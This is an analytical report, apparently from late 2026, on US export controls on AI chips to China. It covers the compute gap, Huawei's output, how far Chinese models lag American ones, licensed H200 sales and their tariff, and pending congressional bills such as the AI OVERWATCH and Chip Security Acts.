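Individual data centres show a similar gap. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to estimate the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. The site is one of the largest AI data centres in China, with up to 286 megawatts for AI equipment, but has only about 7% of the compute of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

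These figures fit the containment prediction well, but the controls are not the only reason for the gap. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that both the controls and limited capital hold Chinese AI companies back. He noted that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Chinese companies would probably have had less compute than American ones even if they could have bought any chip.

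### Are Chinese buyers switching?

The best evidence for the integration view is that China is well into replacing foreign AI chips with its own. Nvidia had about 95% of AI chip sales in China when the controls began, according to an estimate Allen quoted in 2022. Tom's Hardware reported that the research firm TrendForce projected Chinese suppliers would have about half of the country's high-end AI chip market in 2026, and that this market would grow by more than 60% that year.

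But many Chinese companies seem to be using Huawei's chips because they have to, so the change in market share does not prove that they prefer Chinese chips. The United States restricted what they could buy, and the Chinese government pressed them to buy from domestic suppliers. Epoch AI reports that they still choose Nvidia's hardware when they can get it, and the licensed sales of H200s in 2026 suggest the same. They might return to Nvidia if both governments let them, but this becomes less likely as they adapt more of their software to Huawei's chips.

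### How far Chinese models trail

By one measure, Chinese models were about three months behind American ones in December 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared scores on the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. For each major open-weight model, meaning one whose weights can be downloaded, he found the first day a publicly available proprietary model had matched its score. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337 on 3 December. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

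The lag depends partly on when it is measured. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day each day after that, although the model had not changed. Raschka also notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The lag between the best unreleased American and Chinese systems could be longer or shorter than the public one.

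Other studies mostly find a longer lag. They also compare open-weight models with proprietary ones, which is a reasonable proxy for China's lag because the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

- Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many tests.
- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete.
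- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.
- *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones.

The private test results are probably closer to the real lag, because developers can train for public tests and public questions can get into training data by accident. The same study found that the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, so Chinese developers have not been steadily catching up. Wang's estimate of six to nine months fits this evidence, and Raschka's 93 days is probably near the low end of the plausible range.

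### Why a small gap does not show that the controls failed

Chinese models trail American ones by much less than the gap in compute suggests. If the cost of training a given model falls fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, a country with a seventh to a ninth of its rival's compute should trail by 17 to 19 months. The measured lags are between three and ten months. At the same rate, a four-month lag would correspond to the rival having only 1.6 times as much compute, and a ten-month lag to 3.2 times as much.

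One possible explanation is that the controls burden the United States but hardly affect Chinese models. In at least three other explanations, the controls still reduce what Chinese developers can do.

The most basic limit on the controls is that training the best models does not take most of a country's chips. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. By the earlier calculation, a run of 10^26 operations needs about 33,000 H200s for 90 days. On paper, Huawei's 2026 output could support 27 such runs at once, so the controls cannot prevent China from completing one.

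The controls can still limit other work that requires chips, such as testing new methods and serving customers. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A Chinese company short of chips can adopt methods that others publish, but it can test fewer of its own. It would then stay a few months behind as long as useful ideas kept spreading, and fall further behind if American companies got better at keeping those ideas secret.

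Chinese developers can also use the answers of stronger American models to train their own, a technique called distillation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to companies short of compute because they can pay for a difficult answer once and use it many times.

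Sources disagree about how much distillation contributes. A U.S. official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side gave a measurement, and each has an interest in its answer. AsiaOne also reports that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Distillation helps developers follow the leaders closely, which is consistent with Chinese models staying a short way behind without catching up.

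The third explanation is that Chinese companies have more American compute than the controls are supposed to allow. Most of it is probably remote access, at about a million H100-equivalents. Diversion is harder to estimate. Epoch AI thinks smuggled memory supported about 150,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and another 80,000 in 2026, equal to roughly 120,000 and 40,000 H100s. It inferred these amounts from unusual growth in two distributors' revenue and calls the estimate highly speculative. The estimate covers only memory, so any complete Nvidia chips that reached China illegally would be extra.

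In November 2026, the United States and its AI companies moved against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation (Parekh 2026, *AI*). Parekh expects the American lead to grow from three to six months now to nine months, and Ahmed also gives nine months as the upper end in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026). If the lead does grow over the next year while Chinese chip output keeps rising, that will be fairly good evidence that smuggling, renting and distillation had kept it small. If it stays at three or four months, better algorithms and Chinese engineering will look like more important reasons that China has kept close.

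### What would China have built without the controls?

Any estimate of the controls' effect depends on assumptions about what China would have done without them. Public funding gives no sign that the controls caused a jump in state spending. China announced more than $100 billion in chip subsidies in 2014, eight years before the AI chip controls, and a further $47.5 billion fund in 2024. But these are only the most visible programmes, and private companies may have responded more strongly.

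Chinese chip designers were also catching up before the controls, while they could still use foreign factories, so the later part of that progress cannot simply be credited to the controls. According to an older analysis by Epoch AI, the best Western chips were about ten times as fast as the best Chinese ones in 2018 and only three times as fast when Huawei's 910C was competing with Nvidia's B200. The BR100, a Chinese chip released in 2022, was allegedly the fastest on the market for a short time.

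The 910C also makes China's progress since 2022 look more independent than it was. Many of its processors came from TSMC, and its memory came from South Korea. Huawei obtained about $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024 despite the controls. The 950 relies much more on SMIC. Its two processors are about 400 square millimetres each, compared with about 665 for the two in the 910C. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made them smaller because too many large ones would be defective with SMIC's process. Epoch counts a 950 as half an H100 and a 910C as about four-fifths. The 950 handles 8-bit and 4-bit numbers better, but losing access to TSMC clearly hurt Huawei.

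These losses support Allen's 2022 argument that controls on the means of making chips would keep Chinese designers from supplying the customers they gained from a ban on chip sales. With the ban alone, Huawei could have kept ordering from TSMC and buying Korean memory. Because the United States imposed both the ban and the controls, Huawei has had more demand than it can meet.

The effects of the chip ban should therefore appear mainly in orders, revenue and software, and to some extent they do. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise by 60% this year. Epoch AI says Chinese developers are beginning to help improve Huawei's software, as Huang fears, and that these developers could give Huawei early knowledge of new model designs. It still considers the software years behind CUDA.

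Controls on inputs can also encourage China to develop substitutes. Until the U.S. restricted HBM sales in December 2024, Chinese chip designers could buy it from Korea and had little reason to wait for CXMT's. CXMT's HBM production is forecast to grow twentyfold over three years, perhaps partly in response to that control. Restricting equipment instead of chips, as ITIF prefers, carries the same risk, although lithography machines and memory have so far taken much longer to replace than chip designs.

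A rough calculation suggests that the controls have reduced China's compute, even after counting the help they gave Huawei. Suppose half of Huawei's 2026 output, or 440,000 H100-equivalents, would not exist without the controls. If the market were open and Nvidia sold half of the chips in Huang's estimate, China would account for about 5% of Nvidia's revenue, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents if compute is proportional to revenue. Licensed sales at the autumn 2026 rate supply about 2%, or 460,000. China would then have lost about 700,000 H100-equivalents from Nvidia because of the controls and gained 440,000 from Huawei. The result depends on these assumptions, and it would change if Beijing had restricted American chips even without the controls.

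The balance could also change over time. If Huawei reaches 12 million H100-equivalents in 2030 and even a tenth of them result from the controls, its gain that year will be 1.2 million, more than the 700,000 that China loses in this example. But China's demand for American chips would probably have grown by then, so its loss would also be larger than today's. Supporters of containment who expect decisive advances in AI before 2030 have reason to accept a stronger Huawei later, while those who expect AI to spread over decades have more reason to worry about it.

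## What happened when the United States allowed H200 sales?

Defenders of President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China gave it all three purposes. When he announced it on 8 December 2025, Trump limited sales to "approved customers in China" and promised the U.S. government a 25% cut. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes him saying it would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the sales with an argument for integration. The January 2026 rule that carried out the decision cited the need to maintain U.S. technological superiority, which is closer to containment.

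BIS approved almost 880,000 chips in the following months. China probably received about a tenth of that number before Nvidia stopped shipping them in November.

### Which chips, how many and for whom

The Bureau of Industry and Security rule moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200 is well within the rule's performance limits. AMD's MI325X is barely within them, with a total processing performance of 20,800 against a limit of 21,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China*. Officials probably chose the limits to fit these two products.

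To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip also had to be on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. A new chip designed for China, as the H20 was, would therefore not qualify.

The volume limit is 50% of the total that U.S. customers have received since the product's launch. If American customers had bought two million H200s, for example, China could buy up to one million. The limit stops rising once American customers move to newer chips. But each product has its own limit, so MI325X sales wouldn't count against the H200 limit. The limits don't depend on how much compute China already has.

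The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American orders and show that it will not use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. The second requirement could be the strictest condition in a shortage, because TSMC makes both the H200 and the newer Blackwell chips.

The laboratory that tests each shipment must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the sale. The test prevents exporters from sending better chips than they declared, but it cannot show who will use the chips.

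BIS relies on information from the exporter and the buyer. The exporter must describe how the buyer will screen its customers and physically protect the chips, and must list intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to users the licence does not cover.

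Read literally, the condition on weights is hard to reconcile with open-weight models. Alibaba runs a cloud business and publishes the weights of many Qwen models. To enforce the condition, BIS would have to find out which chips had trained a particular model after those chips were already in China. BIS promises routine checks on the certifications, but it would find it much harder to detect a broken promise about how the chips are used than a false statement about their performance.

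### A 25% charge collected at the border

The January rule contains no fee. For the H200, the administration replaced the legally doubtful 15% share of H20 revenue with an import duty.

Trump imposed the duty on 14 January 2026 through a proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*. He acted under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows a president to restrict imports that threaten national security.

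1. Nvidia brings chips made abroad into the United States for testing.
2. Customs officials charge 25% of their value, because the chips are not for one of the exempt uses, such as American data centres, research or repairs.
3. The laboratory tests a sample, and the exporter sends the results to BIS.
4. The chips leave for China. The importer cannot reclaim the duty, because the proclamation rules out the refund that customs law often allows when goods leave again.

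White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes the duty as applying to chips not intended for use in the United States, which is the basis for the objection that it is in effect an unconstitutional export tax. Most chips that stay in the country are exempt, and those bound for China enter the United States only because BIS requires U.S. testing. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled that a federal harbour charge could not apply to exports, partly because it was based on the value of the cargo and not on the services shippers used. The H200 duty is also based on value.

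The duty applies when chips enter the country, which favours the government because Section 232 covers imports and courts have usually given presidents wide latitude under that law. But the security rationale fits this duty poorly. The proclamation finds that the United States depends too heavily on imported chips and aims to encourage domestic manufacturing, and taxing chips that are about to leave does little to reduce that dependence. Its main text does not mention China. The courts may never decide whether the duty is lawful, because the companies best placed to sue are the exporters that wanted permission to sell.

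### The licensing record

The House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records on 19 November alongside *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Export licence applications are normally confidential, but the Export Control Reform Act allows the committee to disclose them in the national interest. According to the committee, applicants requested licences for 3.4 million chips and received approval for more than 879,000.

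PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives the exact total as 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips across 21 applications, as of 11 May 2026. BIS had therefore approved about 26% of the chips the companies asked to sell. The Defense Department has identified the four buyers named in the table as having ties to the Chinese military.

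| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of all approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent and its subsidiaries | 150,000 | 17% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 9% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 5% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| All other buyers | 607,868 | 69% |

These figures cover shipments that the records described as "approved, not shipped", according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

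The Pentagon's list of companies linked to the Chinese military is separate from the export rules, and being on it does not by itself prevent a company from receiving a licence. BIS asks whether a buyer is a "military end user", a narrower legal category. The Pentagon can still recommend denial when BIS refers an application to it. The Pentagon added some of the buyers to its list only after BIS had approved their licences.

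The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reported in May that about ten Chinese companies, including ByteDance and JD.com, had permission to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. Tencent's total is exactly twice that, so the limit may have applied to each subsidiary or licence. Ten allowances of 75,000 would be 750,000 chips, most of the approved total. A uniform cap may therefore explain much of the gap between requests and approvals.

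### Did BIS examine the buyers closely enough?

Chris McGuire, a former U.S. official who has written about the controls for the Council on Foreign Relations, called it "astonishing" that companies with Chinese military designations received more than 30% of the chips. He said this "calls into question whether Commerce conducted any serious national security review". The 30% figure is correct for approvals, but the records do not show how many chips those companies received. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, also accused BIS of approving licences "with little scrutiny".

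The Institute for Progress objects to the H200 itself because it is far over the control threshold. The institute's work on the B30A showed that a buyer can cheaply make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. By that reasoning, the approval of 880,000 chips matters more than the H200 being a generation behind.

BIS replied that several agencies take part in licensing decisions and that it had told Congress about denials as well as approvals. It also pointed to the additional security requirements in the January rule. Nvidia said that all its shipments were legal and that the review had taken more than half a year, "with approvals subject to strict conditions and limited volumes". Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, thought that approving about one chip in four showed BIS was not approving everything.

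These replies describe the process but include no findings about particular buyers. Rasgon's ratio is also weak evidence of scrutiny if BIS mostly applied the same cap to everyone. Exporters can also make any approval rate look strict by requesting more than they expect to get.

According to the committee, every application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low", so the ratings could not have helped officials distinguish safer buyers from riskier ones. Nvidia's applications also named two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, that committee chairman Brian Mast called suspected "smuggling fronts". The New York Times had found that both had empty offices and connections to companies under sanctions. Mast's wording left unclear whether BIS had approved sales to them, so the evidence about the two companies is stronger against Nvidia's screening of its partners than against BIS's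 decisions.

### Beijing's permission

A Chinese company with an American licence still needed its own government's approval. Beijing changed its position several times during 2026, and buyers changed their plans in response.

- **January:** Chinese companies reportedly ordered about two million H200s. China blocked the chips at customs, then conditionally cleared ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 between them, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia's H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*.
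- **May:** About ten companies had American clearance, but none had received a chip, and Beijing had told them to wait. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, joined Trump's trip to Beijing to try to break the deadlock.
- **August:** ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026) reported, citing the Financial Times. Several other companies were expecting similar allocations.
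- **November:** Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Beijing was blocking purchases to protect its chip industry and avoid depending on the United States, according to The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*. This explanation is plausible but awkward for Lutnick, who had wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Beijing may still have wanted some H200s, however. LexisNexis' *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports, sources say*, a republished Reuters report, described Beijing's January clearance as an attempt to balance China's need for compute against the growth of its own industry.

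The two governments may also have set conditions that no buyer could meet. Blockport's *Nvidia H200 Licenses Approved but Shipments Blocked by China* reports that American licences required companies to use the chips inside China, while Chinese regulators told them to use the chips only abroad. Blockport is not a strong source, but the January rule supports its account of the American condition. BIS offers case-by-case review only for users located in China or Macau and keeps the presumption of denial for Chinese companies elsewhere. A Chinese company that followed Beijing's guidance and put its H200s in Malaysia would have faced that presumption.

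It is still unclear how buyers resolved this conflict when deliveries began. TechRepublic reports that Beijing eased its restrictions but continued to limit the chips' use in China, and The Next Web doubts that the first deliveries went to the mainland. The chips' location matters for both sides of the American debate. H200s in Chinese data centres could take sales from Huawei, while H200s abroad would add to Chinese companies' compute without replacing Chinese chips at home.

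### A $2.4 billion quarter with few orders

Nvidia made $2.4 billion in licensed sales of H200s and other Hopper chips to China in the quarter to October 2026. On 17 November Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, told analysts that the company's forecast included no more such sales, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Three days later Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, described "a paucity of orders from the Chinese on the H200s" and linked it to China's effort to develop its own chips. He added that China was probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

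Both accounts can be true, partly because Nvidia reports revenue when it delivers chips, which may be months after a customer orders them. Chinese companies reportedly placed their large orders in January, and the first deliveries came in the summer. The autumn revenue could therefore reflect old orders that Beijing had finally allowed, while few new ones were arriving.

The sales were also small compared with the 879,868 chips BIS had approved. At an assumed price of $20,000 to $30,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 to 120,000 H200s. That is 9–14% of the approved total and at most 6% of the two million that Chinese companies reportedly ordered.

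The January orders suggest that Chinese companies wanted the chips, and Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, attributed the limited sales to Beijing's refusal to authorize imports. Bessent's description fits the orders that Beijing permitted better than it fits what Chinese companies wanted. Weak orders also helped his argument that the United States needed no further restrictions on older chips.

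Nvidia still had unused approvals when it stopped shipping, so it did not stop for lack of American licences. Weak orders may have been the reason. But the halt became public within a week of Huang's resignation, when Congress was about to hold hearings on diversion, so political pressure may have contributed. If Nvidia stopped because of that pressure, a quarter without H200 sales will be poor evidence about Chinese demand.

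### How much compute the approvals would add

The effect on China's compute depends on how many of the approved chips Chinese companies eventually receive. The table converts several quantities of chips into H100-equivalents. An H200 counts as one, and AMD's MI325X counts as 1.3 based on its TPP. The last column uses the earlier estimate that a 90-day training run of 10^26 operations requires about 32,500 H200s.

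| Case | H100-equivalents | Compared with Huawei's 2026 output | Training runs at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed sales in the quarter to October | 80,000–120,000 | 9–14% | 2–3 |
| All approved chips, if all are H200s | 880,000 | 100% | 27 |
| All approved chips, if all are MI325Xs | 1.16 million | 130% | 35 |
| All requested chips, if all are H200s | 3.4 million | 390% | 104 |

Since the approvals cover both products, the true figure for all approved chips is between the two middle rows. Even the lower figure would match Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's total output in 2026 and be close to the million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies are thought to rent abroad.

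If China received 880,000 H200s in one year, they would add 80% to the 1.1 million H100-equivalents that its own companies make. Nvidia's remaining output would be about 11 times China's supply from both sources, compared with 21 times if China received no H200s. If China received the 80,000 to 120,000 chips that the autumn revenue implies, the ratio would still be about 19.

Speed alone probably understates the H200's value to China. Each chip has 141 gigabytes of the high-bandwidth memory that Huawei is short of, and it runs Nvidia's more mature software. But Chinese companies that buy H200s may rent fewer chips abroad, which would offset some of the compute they gain.

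### Results for each aim

From a containment standpoint, the decision has done little damage so far, but the January rule is only part of the reason. BIS approved about a quarter of the chips requested, and the administration kept Blackwell chips out of the programme. But the approved chips could still have nearly doubled the supply that Chinese companies had from domestic makers. Beijing's restrictions, and later Nvidia's halt, kept deliveries far below what Washington had allowed. The United States controls neither, and both could end while licences remain available.

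The decision also did little to make China dependent on American chips. Beijing allowed in some H200s while Chinese chipmakers could not meet demand, and apparently tried to keep many of the chips out of the domestic market. Huawei keeps its customers under those terms. Bessent explained that China was building its own chips, which suggests that even a senior official content with the existing limits did not think the sales had changed China's plans.

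Supporters of integration can fairly reply that Chinese companies never had a free choice. Orders for two million H200s would be strong evidence that many of them still preferred Nvidia's chips more than three years after the first controls. They also still buy a lot from Nvidia besides licensed Hopper chips. Inquisitr reports that customers in China and Hong Kong supplied about 9.5% of Nvidia's revenue in the autumn quarter, or $11 billion, and only about a fifth of that came from licensed Hopper sales. The H200 programme is therefore better evidence of how willing the Chinese government is to accept dependence than of how closely Nvidia's software ties users to its chips.

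The U.S. government gained some money but no documented concession from China. If customs officials valued the chips at their sale price, a 25% duty on $2.4 billion of sales would raise $600 million, less than the federal government spends in an hour. The duty would have raised $4.4–6.6 billion if every approved chip had sold at the assumed prices. It also either reduced Nvidia's profit or made its chips more expensive for Chinese buyers. A higher price would have worked against the effort to keep those buyers using American technology.

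Approving the sales also reduced what the United States could get in return for the chips later. Beijing could let its companies buy H200s without conceding anything, so offering the same chips in a negotiation would add little. The offer could become valuable again if Washington credibly withdrew the licences. But Beijing had already turned away chips its companies had ordered, which suggests it values H200s much less than the companies do.

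## What does Congress want the controls to do?

Congress did not vote on the H20 reversal or the decision to allow H200 sales. Many legislators in both parties now want limits that a president cannot relax in a trade deal. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that a senior House Republican released a compromise version of the annual defence bill on 8 December 2026, with three measures on chips. The House could vote on the bill that week, but it was not yet law.

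Most of the proposals aim for containment, which means limiting China's AI capability. One instead aims to make sure that American companies get chips before Chinese companies do.

### How Congress can limit a president

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations. As Khawam (2026) explains in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, presidents control exports because Congress has delegated part of that power to them by statute, so Congress can take some of it back. Opponents of a chip law say it would intrude on the president's authority over foreign affairs. Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, thinks the precedents favour Congress. In the defence bill for fiscal year 1999, for example, Congress moved control of satellite exports from the Commerce Department to the State Department because of concerns about technology reaching China.

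The practical obstacle is the president's veto, which Congress can override only with a two-thirds vote in each house. Sponsors try to attach chip measures to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, because vetoing it also rejects a year of military policy. Trump vetoed the NDAA in 2020, and Congress overrode him. Congress can also hold hearings and publish licensing records. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published records of the H200 licences.

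The table gives the position on 8 December 2026.

| Bill | Main purpose | Leading backers | Main vote | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Let Congress review chip sales; ban the best chips | Mast (R), Banks (R), Warren (D) | House committee, 42–2 | In the compromise defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Detect smuggled chips | Huizenga (R), Foster (D), Cotton (R) | House committee, 42–0 | In the compromise defence bill |
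| MATCH Act | Keep chipmaking machines from China | Baumgartner (R) | Approved by House committee | In the compromise defence bill, softened |
| Remote Access Security Act | Control rented compute | Lawler (R) | Full House, 369–22 | Not enacted; the defence bill has a related requirement |
| GAIN AI Act | Serve American buyers first | Banks (R) | Senate, 77–20, within a defence bill | Dropped in 2025 |

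Some of these votes are better evidence of support than others. The 42–0 vote in March 2026 was on the Chip Security Act alone (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*), while the 77–20 vote was on the whole 2025 defence bill. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reports that the GAIN AI Act was in a package of amendments that leaders considered noncontroversial, which meant few senators had to take a position on it.

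### Reviewing sales and banning the best chips

Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act ten days after Trump announced H200 sales. It copies a procedure that Congress has used for arms exports since the 1970s. Under the bill's original text (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI OVERWATCH Act*, 2025), the procedure would work as follows:

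1. Before approving a sale to a Chinese company, BIS sends two congressional committees the application, with the number of chips, the buyer, the licence conditions and several certifications.
2. BIS waits at least 30 days.
3. During that time, Congress can enact a joint resolution forbidding the sale.
4. The president can veto the resolution, and Congress can try to override the veto.

A president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to consider a resolution. Both houses would have to pass it in less than three weeks to leave time for an override. Khawam reports that members have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales and that none has stopped a sale.

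Congress has had more influence over arms sales before the formal notice. The State Department usually tells the committees about a sale privately and generally waits if a committee leader objects, though no statute requires this. In February 2025 the Trump administration went ahead with $8 billion of arms sales to Israel despite such an objection, so Khawam doubts that an administration opposed to the chip law would cooperate informally. The chip law's more reliable benefit is that legislators would know who was buying before BIS approved the sale.

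The original text would have required BIS to certify, among other things, that a sale would not harm the U.S. advantage over China in total installed computing power. Read literally, this test would block almost any sale to China, because each chip adds to China's total. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), a summary of the Senate version from Senator Jim Banks' office, does not list this test. It lists certifications on American supply, factory capacity, prohibited users and remote access, which largely repeat the January 2026 rule on the H200. The Senate version therefore seems to leave room for H200 sales.

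Chips better than the H200 face stricter treatment. The version that Mast's committee approved in January 2026 required BIS to refuse all licences for them and did not let the president waive this rule. It also barred chips that first went on sale in 2026 or later and exceeded a lower threshold, to stop Nvidia from designing another chip just under the limit, as it had with the H20.

The Senate version shortened the ban from two years to 18 months, according to a news item that Senator Jim Banks' office republished (*Tech*, 2026). Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised the H200 approvals, told Reuters that the December text would also ban Blackwell exports to China for 18 months. If the ban became law in December 2026, it would end in June 2028, about seven months before the end of Trump's term. By then Blackwell chips would be several years old, and a president might find them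 easier to trade away.

The original bill would also have helped spread the American AI stack. American cloud companies could have earned an exemption from licensing for chips they own and control in most third countries. To qualify, a company would have had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States and be no more than 10% owned by companies based in countries such as China. A supporter of diffusion could therefore vote for the same bill as a supporter of containment.

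The original text also ordered the Director of National Intelligence to determine whether China would reduce its efforts to make its own chips if it could buy American ones. Supporters of containment and integration disagree on this point. BIS would have had to cancel existing licences and refuse new ones until shortly after the administration delivered a national strategy that included the Director's answer. The Senate summary still includes the strategy but doesn't mention cancelling or refusing licences.

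### Finding smuggled chips

The Chip Security Act is meant to enforce whatever limits are in place. The text published by the House Select Committee on China would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that chips have a way to verify their location before companies export them. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a think tank that supports tight controls, lists about equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats among the House sponsors.

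The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft amendment from July, would have accepted several methods, including on-site audits, certification by an American company that keeps control of the chips, and timed signals, or pings, from a trusted server.

A ping can limit how far away a chip could be because signals in optical fibre travel at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in the Malaysian state of Johor gets a reply from a chip within 5 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 500 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel there and back. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Johor, would need at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. The method depends on secure software, since a chip's owner might try to have another device answer for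 it.

Location checks could help any of the three strategies. Containment requires keeping chips out of China, integration requires distinguishing permitted sales from illegal ones, and a government bargaining with chips gets less for them if the buyer can smuggle them instead. This may help explain the unanimous committee vote. However, the checks would not show who is using a chip, so they would not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Johor.

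### Rented chips and chipmaking machines

Export law applies more clearly to moving a product than to letting someone use it over the internet. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let BIS require a licence for remote access to controlled chips. The act is not one of the three chip measures in the compromise defence bill, but McGuire said that bill would make Commerce require a licence for remote access. A statute would be harder to reverse than the remote-access rule that BIS issued in November.

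The MATCH Act is meant to stop China from getting advanced chipmaking equipment through foreign suppliers, according to Rocco in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*. Many Dutch and Japanese machines contain American technology, which gives Washington a legal basis for restricting their sale. McGuire says that negotiators softened the original bill, but that it would still ban the use of U.S. technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can buy now.

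This bill would reinforce the equipment controls that, as Allen argued, keep Huawei from filling the orders Nvidia loses. ITIF also prefers equipment controls to broad chip bans. The cost falls largely on allied companies such as ASML, whose governments may resist while the United States allows H200 sales to China.

### American buyers first

Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote the GAIN AI Act to deal with chip shortages in the United States. It would have required chipmakers to fill outstanding American orders before selling advanced chips to China and other countries of concern, and barred them from offering foreign buyers better prices. Supporters quoted in Briefly's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* said small businesses and startups should not have to wait behind China's technology giants.

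This aim can lead to different decisions from containment. If American buyers had all the chips they wanted, the GAIN AI Act would allow sales that containment would forbid. In a shortage, the act would block the sale of even a fairly weak chip if making it used factory capacity needed for American orders.

The industry split largely between chip buyers and sellers. Briefly's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* names Microsoft as a supporter and Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association as opponents. Microsoft, which buys huge numbers of AI chips, would have gained priority for them over Chinese competitors. Nvidia would have lost some freedom to choose its customers. It said at the time that it never deprived American customers to serve others, and that the bill tried to solve a nonexistent problem.

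Current sales to China are too small to cause much of a shortage. Licensed Hopper sales were about 2% of Nvidia's revenue in the autumn quarter, so selling equivalent chips to other customers would have increased their supply by only about 2%. An open Chinese market might take 5–9% of Nvidia's sales, which would matter more to buyers who were already waiting.

Negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act from the final defence bill in 2025 after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it, according to Khawam. The January 2026 rule kept its main idea by requiring exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders. The original AI OVERWATCH Act went further, requiring BIS to certify that there were enough chips and major components, such as high-bandwidth memory, to meet all American demand. During a shortage, that condition alone could have stopped every sale to China. FDD Action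 (2026) still defends the principle, arguing that American companies should not have to wait behind buyers from rival countries while computing capacity is scarce.

### What happened to the bill expected in November

According to *Lutnick joins Trump's China trip as Congress moves to tighten chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bloomberg reported on 15 November 2026 that a bipartisan bill on AI chips and chipmaking equipment could pass within weeks. The bill was almost certainly the package of the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts that is now part of the defence bill.

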